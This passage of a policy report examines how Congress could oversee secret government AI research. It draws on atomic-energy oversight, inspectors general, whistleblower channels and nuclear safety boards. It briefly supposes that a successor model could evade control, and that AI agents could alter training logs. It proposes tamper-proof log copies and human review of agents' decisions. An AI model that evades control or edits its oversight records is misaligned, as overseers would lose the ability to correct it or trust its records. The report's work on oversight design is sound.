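The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the only permanent joint committee in modern times to have had the power to write bills. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which sent identical versions to the House and Senate. If the two chambers passed different texts, committee members negotiated the compromise. From 1963, Congress had to authorize the Atomic Energy Commission's entire budget each year, and the committee wrote the authorization bill.

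The committee could also intervene before some decisions took effect. From 1951 the AEC had to submit any plan to share secret atomic data with another country and then wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later added waiting periods for other decisions and could cancel a military cooperation agreement by passing a resolution within 60 days. The Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling later ended such vetoes.

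In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who later wrote *Government of the Atom* (1963), called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation." They emphasized that the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending, which allowed it to help make them. Few other legislators understood atomic energy or could see the secret data, so Congress almost always followed a united committee, even against the president. In 1960 Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained that it was unclear which policy decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Atomic Energy Commission.

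The committee could also damage the career of an official who withheld information. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, refused to give the committee some information because he was also President Eisenhower's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the committee for part of that time, fought him for years. Strauss declined another term, and in 1959 Anderson led the opposition when the Senate voted 49–46 against confirming him as commerce secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the next AEC chairman, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

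### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

On September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American officials had expected. Strauss, then an ordinary commissioner, urged his colleagues to respond with a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion larger, with no known limit.

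Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, reports that scientists had studied the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but Truman seemed to know nothing about it until Strauss mentioned it to one of the president's aides in October 1949. A president's legal authority over a secret program evidently did not guarantee that he knew what its researchers were considering.

The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. The president had appointed these nine scientists under the 1946 act, and all had clearances. Their chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Eight of them met on October 29 and 30, after consulting intelligence officials, diplomats and military leaders. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe but had written a cautious letter that leaned toward building the bomb.

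The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, but recommended producing more explosive material and developing atomic bombs for battlefield use. It gave a concerted hydrogen bomb program a better than even chance of success within five years, but warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs. Using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and they feared that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs could have global effects. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.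 They also thought restraint might set an example that limited "the totality of war".

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they would have made American restraint conditional on other countries pledging the same. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country could not finish the bomb without a test that others would probably detect. This made research on the hydrogen bomb much easier to limit than research on AI. The agency in the reference case could train and test its successor model in one building, and nothing comparable to an explosion would alert a foreign government.

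In November 1949, AEC chairman David Lilienthal sent Truman the views of the five commissioners, who were also split (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb at that time. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean argued that a public promise not to build it would give Moscow a potential monopoly.

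### The committee's case for building it

Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, had written much of the 1946 act and now chaired the joint committee. He and the committee's staff director, William Borden, were already looking for ways to increase the country's nuclear strength. On October 10, McMahon had lunch with Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, two Berkeley physicists who had come to Washington to promote the Super. Hewlett and Duncan wrote that the lunch left all of them more convinced.

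A subcommittee then visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned enthusiastic. Oppenheimer summed up the committee's mood in a letter to Conant: "We must have a super, and we must have it fast." The commissioners told Truman that he should decide soon partly because the committee was about to act.

McMahon answered the advisers in a letter to Truman. He accused them of inconsistency for treating the Super as a uniquely terrible weapon while arguing that ordinary atomic bombs could serve the same military purpose. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy, and he saw no moral difference between the two attacks. He also pointed out that the AEC's plans had included a hydrogen bomb by about 1958 and that no one in authority had objected. He thought the Soviet test was a reason to speed up.

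The charge of inconsistency was only partly fair. A weapon can be far more dangerous to civilians than existing ones and still add little military strength if few targets are large enough to need it. McMahon accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, but he also listed fleets, oil fields and groups of air bases as targets.

His objection to a pledge was stronger. The United States had insisted since 1946 that atomic weapons required international inspection, and it would now be relying on a "mere paper pledge" for a worse weapon. He doubted that detecting a Soviet test would help if the United States was by then far behind. His main argument was that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

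Truman complained of being "blitzed", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. He referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. The three men met Truman for about seven minutes on January 31, 1950. Lilienthal explained his objections, but Truman had already made up his mind.

That day Truman ordered the AEC to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. According to a later State Department memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the AEC and the Defense Department would jointly decide the program's scale and pace, and work on delivering the weapon would start at the same time. In March Truman approved preparations for production, after the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who knew the early hydrogen bomb studies, had spied for the Soviets.

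Truman (1950) announced the decision to the public in the short *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*. He said the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. He barred officials from releasing anything more without his approval. Lilienthal and McMahon had disagreed about the bomb, but both had wanted a public debate. The commissioners had advised Truman that discussing it in general terms would reveal no secrets. Congress could likewise debate limits on AI research in public without naming a program.

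### Whether Soviet tests justified the committee

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT. In August 1953, the Soviets tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion, with a force of about 400,000 tons. They tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, with a force of about 1.6 million tons. McMahon's forecast was more accurate than that of the advisers, who had doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade.

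Soviet scientists had also started work before Truman's order, so American restraint could not have kept them from starting. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet weapons, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. The joint committee's defenders can reasonably say that it saved the United States from facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without one of its own.

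Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, nevertheless judged the advisers basically right in his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The 1953 Soviet weapon was less powerful than a purely atomic bomb that the United States had tested nine months earlier. York argued that waiting for that Soviet test before starting an all-out program would have added little risk for the United States. He was writing with hindsight, since nobody in 1949 knew how quickly the Soviets would move. But his argument weakens McMahon's claim that only a crash program could prevent disaster, because continued study and a large atomic arsenal might have been enough protection for a few years.

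Calculations in 1950 also showed that the design for the Super that both sides were arguing about would probably fail. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach only in 1951. If Truman had accepted a ban on building the bomb but allowed theoretical research, that discovery might have happened anyway. A limit on AI training runs would have the same weakness if it did not cover small experiments.

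McMahon's argument for finishing first is weaker for automated AI research, because a successor model that evades control could harm the country that built it, unlike a bomb in storage. The argument still applies if a rival would otherwise gain a decisive military advantage. A committee hearing secret reports about Chinese AI would feel the same pressure McMahon did.

The joint committee was a strong overseer by the standard of the five questions. It knew about the program, could see inside it, had staff who could follow the science, and could write laws to stop it, and no agency could dismiss its members. But it did not restrain the research, because its leaders thought going too slowly was the greater danger. An overseer also has to want to enforce the limit, or at least have a legal duty to.

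No such duty existed in 1949, when the advisers were recommending a new policy and McMahon only had to persuade the president to reject it. If a statute had banned the hydrogen bomb, he would have had to win votes in both chambers to repeal it. But the repeal bill would have gone to his own committee, and Congress usually followed that committee's lead. If lifting a limit on AI research takes a resolution of Congress, a second committee should therefore be able to send its own recommendation to the floor.

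The advisers' positions were much less secure than the committee's. In November 1953, Borden, who had recently left the committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC, by then under Strauss, held a security hearing on charges that included Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the commissioners voted 4–1 to end his clearance, citing his character and associations, with Smyth dissenting. The Energy Department threw out the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

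Outside experts who review a secret AI program would depend on clearances in the same way. If the agency running the program could revoke those clearances, a scientist who recommended stopping a training run would risk losing access to the field's most important work. Congress could give reviewers fixed terms and let them appeal a revocation to officials outside the agency.

### How the overseers became promoters

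An agency or committee is "captured" when it starts to serve the interests of the program it is supposed to check. The hydrogen bomb decision does not fit this definition well, because most commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opposed the bomb and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed them toward it. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee had been fairly passive until late 1949, then began urging a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand. The committee's members shared a mission from early on, and few joined to slow nuclear development.

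In a pamphlet about itself, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) explained that its "watchdog" work included making sure the atomic program made "adequate progress". The committee also boasted that it had "expedited and supported" the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered ships and an expanded program of nuclear power. Symington was shocked by the committee's closeness to the AEC and the Pentagon, and especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars.

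Power Magazine reported that the AEC benefited from its friendly overseer and used the committee as protection against the White House. The relationship was hard to challenge because secrecy kept legislators outside the committee from seeing the evidence they would need. Because one committee did the work of both chambers, bills also lost their usual second review. The main exception was the House Appropriations Committee, which kept its separate power over funding and often fought with the joint committee.

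The AEC's double role caused more trouble as companies built reactors near cities. The agency wanted nuclear power to succeed, but it also decided how much companies had to spend on safety. Critics called this a conflict of interest, and in October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors, and the new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production.

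The split did much less to improve oversight of the secret weapons program. The weapons agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, kept supervising the safety of its own plants, and Congress did not create an outside safety board for them until 1988. Congress had separated promotion from regulation in civilian power, where companies, local residents and scientists could argue in public about the risks. Congress could repeat this arrangement for AI if it gave companies an independent regulator but let government agencies that develop AI supervise themselves.

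The joint committee briefly outlasted the AEC. In 1974 the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. The House stripped the joint committee of its legislative power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. Congress divided its files among the committees that took over its subjects, as the US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provides.

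Breaking up the committee also had drawbacks, because a single body had been able to compare the weapons program with civilian research, keep a technical staff together for decades and act quickly on secret matters. Supporters of a joint committee on AI want similar advantages.

Congress could create a joint AI committee with full access to classified programs and the power to write general AI laws, while the armed services and intelligence committees kept their own access to those programs and control of the programs' budgets. This would keep the expertise of a joint committee without giving it a monopoly. Members could serve staggered terms of six or eight years, and the minority party could hire some of the technical staff, so that a dissenting member would not depend on a chairman like McMahon for advice. Congress would also need to decide where in the executive branch to put the regulator.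 The December 2026 bills choose the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, including the AI companies that sell models to the government.

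## Inspectors general and whistleblowers with clearances

Most large agencies already have an internal overseer, the inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency with a separate staff and reports to both its head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created twelve of these offices, and 70 inspectors general now operate under that act and other laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Inspectors general can examine records that a congressional committee would have to request. They also take complaints from employees, who are often the first to know that a secret program has gone wrong.

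### What an inspector general can do

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community oversees programs under the director of national intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this official direct access to records and to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors. An agency may not refuse access just because the material is classified or belongs to a restricted compartment, so on paper the inspector general avoids the need-to-know problem that keeps other auditors out. The inspector general can also take sworn statements, and staff who fail to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts.

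The inspector general can subpoena documents from a company but not from a government agency. If an agency stalls, the inspector general has to complain to the director or to Congress.

Agencies sometimes stall inspectors general. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community described "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. The office has no direct technical access to most records outside the director's headquarters, so it often has to request them through staff who may work closely with, or even for, the person under investigation. In the reference case, the agency's AI staff could decide which training logs to hand over, and when.

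An inspector general also cannot order a program to stop. An inquiry ends in recommendations, which the agency's head may reject or put off. The intelligence inspector general had 84 recommendations open at the end of March 2026.

More than one inspector general could claim jurisdiction over the reference case. The Pentagon's inspector general would cover a defense agency, but if the agency were the NSA, the NSA's own inspector general and the intelligence community's could claim it too. Twelve inspectors general oversee the 18 intelligence agencies, and the intelligence community's inspector general has asked Congress for the power to name a lead office when their work overlaps.

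### When an agency head can block an inquiry

The Inspector General Act, as published by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, generally bars the head of an agency from preventing an audit or investigation. Several security agencies have exceptions. The director of national intelligence may stop any inquiry to protect "vital national security interests", but must send the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The inspector general may then send the committees comments on those reasons. The CIA's director has a similar power.

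The process is slower for the defense secretary, who may block an inspector general's work if it requires access to intelligence matters, sensitive operational plans or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to explain. Those 60 days would cover two-thirds of the reference run. The act gives the energy secretary no such power, so it could be harder to keep an inspector general out of a nuclear weapons laboratory than out of a military data center.

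Agency heads have seldom used these powers openly. In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used the Justice Department's version to delay a report on the CIA, the Contras and crack cocaine for about six months, citing law enforcement concerns.

The clause makes sense for an operation abroad, where a badly timed interview could expose a spy, but much less sense for a data center in the United States, where cleared auditors can read logs without endangering anyone. Congress could require a training run to stop whenever an agency head blocks an inspection of it.

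### The 2004 and 2009 reviews

The CIA began using its harshest interrogation methods in August 2002. Its inspector general, John Helgerson, opened a review in January 2003, after managers reported unauthorized methods and some employees worried that the agency was violating human rights. He finished it in May 2004, 21 months after the harshest methods were first used. He found that interrogators had threatened a prisoner with a gun and a power drill, and had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times. He also questioned whether the waterboarding matched what the Justice Department had approved.

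The review led CIA Director George Tenet to suspend the harsh methods within about a month, although the agency resumed some of them that summer with new legal approval. The leaders of the intelligence committees received the review in 2004, but the other members did not receive it until 2006. In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office.

The review of warrantless surveillance took much longer. The program began in October 2001, but the NSA's inspector general was not allowed to know about it until August 2002. Congress ordered a joint review in 2008, and the inspectors general of five agencies published their unclassified report in July 2009. By then the surveillance court had taken over supervision of the program. Five former officials, including John Yoo and former Attorney General John Ashcroft, had declined interviews or did not agree to them.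 The report found that officials had trouble naming specific cases in which the program had helped stop terrorists.

Both reviews gave Congress facts it had failed to get any other way. But even the faster review took long enough for the machine in the reference case to complete seven 90-day runs. The CIA review also depended on employees and managers coming forward. An inspector general who waits for complaints about AI research may not hear of a breach until the successor model exists.

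### The "urgent concern" route

In 1998, Congress created a way for intelligence staff to bring classified complaints to its committees, and in 2010 it set up a version for the intelligence inspector general. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which mainly means a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

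The process has these steps:

1. The employee or contractor gives the inspector general a written complaint. An oral one will do if writing is not feasible.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence.
3. The director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
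4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. By then the machine in the reference case would have performed about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, nearly a quarter of the run. The fourth step has no deadline, and the statute bars courts from reviewing the director's or inspector general's actions under this process.

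In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint urgent and credible, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, 14 days after receiving it. Maguire did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The Justice Department advised that the deadline did not apply because a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it on September 25 after a public dispute. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

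Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. That closed the gap Maguire had used, but a second complaint stalled at the fourth step.

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint involving Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It concerned an NSA intercept of two foreigners discussing someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The employee alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted an intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime.

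Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) gives a chronology from the employee's lawyers. On June 4, 2025, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. The employee asked for security instructions on June 6. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson judged the first allegation not credible. The employee did not learn of that decision until February 2026. Johnson's office asked Gabbard's lawyers for the security instructions at least monthly but did not get them.

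| Step | Deadline in law | 2019 complaint | 2025 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's first decision | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Director forwards a credible complaint | 7 days | 30 days | Did not apply |
| Director gives security instructions | None | Not needed | None after 263 days |
| Complaint reaches Congress | 21 days if credible | 44 days | 257 days, to eight leaders only |

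On February 2, 2026, the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, showed the complaint to the eight congressional leaders, who had to return it after reading and could not take notes. According to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the complaint was heavily redacted. Officials also withheld the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege. On February 24, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wrote that the employee still had no instructions.

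Gabbard's side had some reasonable arguments. PBS reported that her office denied holding up the complaint, and she said her acting general counsel had never told her about the request for instructions. Fox described the underlying report as the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint. According to Newsday (2026), he also wrote that he would probably not classify the same allegations as an urgent concern but respected his predecessor's decision. None of this explains why instructions on how to talk to cleared legislators should take more than eight months. Gabbard's lawyer pointed out that the law set no deadline for them, and the employee's lawyers conceded that this might be technically correct.

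The Senate's current intelligence bill would require inspectors general to give security instructions within seven days. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 9–8 to reject Senator Ron Wyden's amendment to restore other whistleblower protections. Wyden welcomed the seven-day rule but warned that some employees fear retaliation if the director sees the details of their complaints.

An engineer who wanted to report the reference case would face three further obstacles. First, only current and former staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can use the process, which would exclude those at a military research agency. The intelligence inspector general recently turned away a complaint about misuse of Top Secret information, and referred it elsewhere, because the complainant's employer did not qualify. Second, the agency could again argue that training a model is research and not an intelligence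 activity. Third, no federal law forbids automated AI research, so a warning about its dangers might count as a difference of opinion about policy. A statutory research limit would remove the third obstacle, because the engineer would then be reporting a violation of law.

Few complaints reach Congress even without these obstacles. None of the seven that the office received between October 2025 and March 2026 did so in that period. Three did not meet the definition, two came from people who lacked standing, one was withdrawn and one remained open.

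### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. A 2022 law required 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave no such notice, and the emails to the inspectors general cited only "changing priorities".

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department argued that the law let the president remove inspectors general at any time because the notice rule was in a separate sentence from the removal power, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Judge Ana Reyes rejected this argument in September 2025 and found that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not an "irreparable" harm,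 according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), and that Trump could have fired them again, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Under this ruling, the notice rule gives Congress time to object only if the president chooses to obey it. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that dismissals had reached nearly 20 by June 2026. The administration had also frozen funding for the council that coordinates the offices. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes canceled reports and deleted web pages as well as the firings.

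Presidents can also weaken these offices through appointments. Fox was a senior adviser to the director of national intelligence before taking over the intelligence inspector general's office in October 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Earlier that year, Gabbard had placed another adviser, Dennis Kirk, in that office while he still reported to her. Her spokeswoman said Kirk had found evidence of politicization there. Fox shared the 2025 complaint with Congress, so an inspector general with close ties to a director can still act against the director's interests. But when an inspector general reports no problems, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the office looked for any.

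Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that there would be no more anonymous complaints. Good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties feared a chilling effect on whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

Congress could help enforce the notice rule through its control of spending. If the president dismissed an inspector general who was reviewing a training run, the law could bar spending on that run until Congress had received the reasons and 30 days had passed. A president might still remove the official, but skipping the notice would no longer gain time for the program.

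### What inspectors general have done on AI

In 2019 Atkinson made AI a priority for the intelligence inspector general's office. The office warned that agencies were investing in AI for their missions but showed little sign of investing similarly in oversight. The warning was sound, but most later public audits were about whether agencies were adopting AI properly or quickly enough.

The clearest example is *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration*, published in December 2024 by the department's Office of Inspector General. Congress had ordered inspectors general to check how intelligence agencies were carrying out a 2022 law on AI. The auditors checked the department's intelligence office against 13 requirements, such as appointing an AI lead, hiring staff and buying commercial software. The office had met one of the two requirements it was responsible for.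 The other 11 depended on the director of national intelligence, who had acted on only one.

The auditors discussed risk and called for clear "guard rails". They also recommended AI training for officials, after the intelligence office's chief information officer admitted having no experience deploying AI. But they did not test a model for dangerous abilities or ask how much of its development was under human control.

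The audit also left out AI that the national laboratories build for other intelligence agencies, because it covered only AI that the department funded for its own intelligence work. A secret training program would be most likely to appear in the laboratories' work for other agencies, and the audit would not have covered a successor model that one of those agencies paid a laboratory to train. Teri Donaldson, who signed the audit, was among the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed the next month.

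The intelligence inspector general's earlier work on AI adoption led to several provisions in the intelligence authorization act for 2026. But none of the public descriptions of the 17 completed or ongoing projects in the office's May 2026 report mentioned AI. One project was a "sensitive inspection" of an unnamed program, so the office may be doing more work on AI in secret. Auditors check whether agencies follow rules, and Congress has so far written rules that promote AI adoption. If Congress passed a limit on AI research, inspectors general could audit whether agencies were following a rule meant to address AI's dangers.

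### Protection for cleared staff

The law protects intelligence employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels, and Congress extended this protection to contractors' staff in 2018. Agencies are also forbidden to revoke a security clearance as punishment for reporting.

Enforcing these protections is slow. The intelligence inspector general completed six reprisal investigations between October 2025 and March 2026 and partly upheld one. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023. People who lose a case at their own agency can ask for an outside panel, but the inspector general's office closed only three such requests in those six months and was still evaluating 28.

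The general whistleblower law lets civilian staff at a defense agency outside the intelligence community take some classified information directly to Congress if it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. However, under the Supreme Court's *Egan* ruling, the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot decide whether revoking a clearance was justified.

The AI whistleblower bills mostly address private employers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or serious dangers from AI, including dangers to national security. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. But the bill defines an employer as a "person" connected with commerce, which would probably leave out federal agencies. It could therefore help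 a contractor's engineer more than an agency's staff, though the engineer would still need a lawful way to share classified evidence. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers but also doesn't cover federal employees.

A federal bill could close the gap by naming agencies, military services and national laboratories as employers. It should also protect people who report a danger before they can prove that anyone broke the law.

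### An inspector general for AI research

An inspector general for secret AI programs would need standing access to training logs. Like the committees, the office should get its own continuously updated copy, which neither the program's staff nor its AI agents could edit. The logs would record each job's chips and running time, each change to the training code, and the person or agent that approved each experiment. They need not contain the model's weights, so a spy who stole the logs could not copy the model. But the logs would reveal research methods, so the copy should stay inside the same secure site.

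An inspector general's office would also need machine learning engineers. Inspectors general can already hire outside experts, but each agency's office would struggle to recruit a full team. Congress could instead create a special inspector general to follow AI research across the military, intelligence agencies and national laboratories. It has created temporary special inspectors general for particular issues before, though none is operating now. The new office would not have to settle which agency's inspector general had jurisdiction, but it would lack the existing inspectors general's knowledge of how their agencies work.

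An inspector general who finds reasonable evidence of a breach could have 24 hours to tell the agency's head and 72 hours to tell the committee leaders who receive notices of training runs. In 72 hours, the machine in the reference case would perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of what it would do during the 21-day urgent concern process. Reports made this quickly would sometimes be wrong, so the first could be a short preliminary finding, with a full report due in 30 days.

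The law itself could then pause the run. Spending would stop when the inspector general reported a serious breach, and resume when the agency's head certified in writing to Congress that the agency had fixed it. An inspector general with broad power to stop programs would share responsibility for running them and be less credible as an auditor. This narrower rule avoids most of that problem because the inspector general would decide only whether a breach occurred.

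Everyone who joins the program should receive security instructions for whistleblowers on their first day. These could include the location of a secure room and the names of cleared committee staff, so that no director could delay a complaint by withholding them. The inspector general would send complaints about the research limit to the director and the committees at the same time. The Justice Department has argued since the 1990s that Congress cannot give employees a right to disclose classified information without their superiors' approval. Sending the complaint through the inspector general partly answers that objection, because the inspector general is an executive official.

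When AI agents do most of a program's research, few employees may know enough to report a breach. Technicians could keep the chips running for 90 days without learning who was choosing the experiments. A research limit could require at least two named engineers to review a random sample of the agents' decisions every day and sign a record of what they found. These engineers would know enough to report a breach, and the signed records would make it harder for them to claim later that they had not seen one.

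## Independent boards whose members hold clearances

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they review, but Congress has also created outside boards whose cleared members and staff can examine secret programs without answering to the people who run them. Two are useful models for overseeing secret AI research. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board keeps engineers at nuclear weapons sites, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs. Both have changed what secret programs do, although they can only give advice. In 2026, only one of each board's five seats was filled.

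### Engineers at the weapons plants

For most of the Cold War, the agencies that built nuclear weapons supervised their own safety, and officials often put production first. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, legislators doubted that the Energy Department could both produce weapons and oversee its own safety, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In 1988 Congress created the board, made up of five "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety". The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and at most three may belong to one party. The first chairman, John Conway, had once run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

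The board has about 110 employees, about two-thirds of them in technical jobs, to oversee roughly 100 facilities. Resident inspectors watch daily operations at five of the ten active sites, and the board publishes their weekly reports. It also investigates complaints from workers. One such investigation, finished in 2025, found 19 ways to improve how the Pantex plant in Texas obtains parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly.

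The board cannot fine the department or halt its work. It acts mainly through formal recommendations. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the energy secretary has 45 days after publication to accept or reject a recommendation, in whole or in part, and another 90 days to produce a plan for anything accepted. A secretary who rejects any part of a recommendation must give reasons that legislators, plant workers and neighbors can read. The Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, a history of the board's first 20 years, describes this authority as "effectively action-forcing".

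The Department of Energy (1992) told Congress that it had accepted all 13 recommendations from the board's first two years. The department's *About Board Recommendations* lists 49 issued by 2007, of which 36 were closed and 13 still open. The board has issued about 14 more since. In the latest, from January 2024, it found that Los Alamos had not analyzed accidents such as a truck with radioactive cargo going off a cliff.

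The department has accepted nearly all of these 60-odd recommendations, at least in part, but acceptance does not guarantee action. In 2021 it accepted one on its nuclear safety rules, and five years later it still owed the board parts of the plan.

### A recommendation the department rejected

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. On June 11, 2019, the board recommended stronger protection for workers there. It feared that an accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could cause "acute radiation sickness or fatality in a significant number of individuals", in the words of a notice in the Federal Register (2020). Its suggestions included keeping less tritium in one place, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*.

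The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes nuclear weapons, rejected the recommendation on September 10. Its administrator wrote that work already under way provided adequate protection. Savannah River Site Watch (2019), a local campaign group, called this the first rejection in the board's history.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board stood by its recommendation. It replied that the Department of Energy had not shown its plans would make the risk acceptably low, had not committed to several of them, and would need years to finish many. The department rejected the recommendation again on January 3, 2020. That June, a staff assessment in the board's *Letter to Secretary Brouillette re Recommendation 2019-2* (2020) concluded that the plans still fell short.

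The board then resorted to asking for information. In October 2023 it told the department to report every year on safety improvements at the tritium plant. The department missed the April 4, 2026, deadline for one of these reports, and the board still lists the recommendation as open.

The department may have been right about the risk, since competent engineers can disagree about how much protection is enough. But a second refusal ended the formal process, and the board had no further way to force a change. The process was also slow by the standards of AI research. The first refusal came 91 days after the recommendation. By then, the agency in the reference case would have finished its 90-day training run.

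### The fight over access

On paper, the nuclear safety board has an unusually strong right of access. The energy secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary.

In May 2018 the department claimed much of that judgment for itself by issuing Order 140.1. The order defined the public as people outside the site's boundary, which excluded workers inside it. It also put many lower-hazard facilities off limits, let officials withhold drafts, and required contractors to clear their answers with the department. The board was in poor shape to resist because its members were quarreling and staff morale was low. Its previous chairman, Sean Sullivan, had proposed abolishing it.

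Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for 2020. Under the amended law, the secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for official duties. The board must report refusals to Congress every six months. Congress also confirmed that the board may see drafts, as long as it does not publish them. The department replaced the order, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how to work together.

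The dispute resumed after about four years. On March 10, 2026, two senior officials instructed the department's field offices not to give drafts to the board, and to send any request that might exceed the board's authority to headquarters for legal review. In April the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) objected that Congress had rejected these positions. Some department officials also argued that they did not have to answer certain requests while the board lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act.

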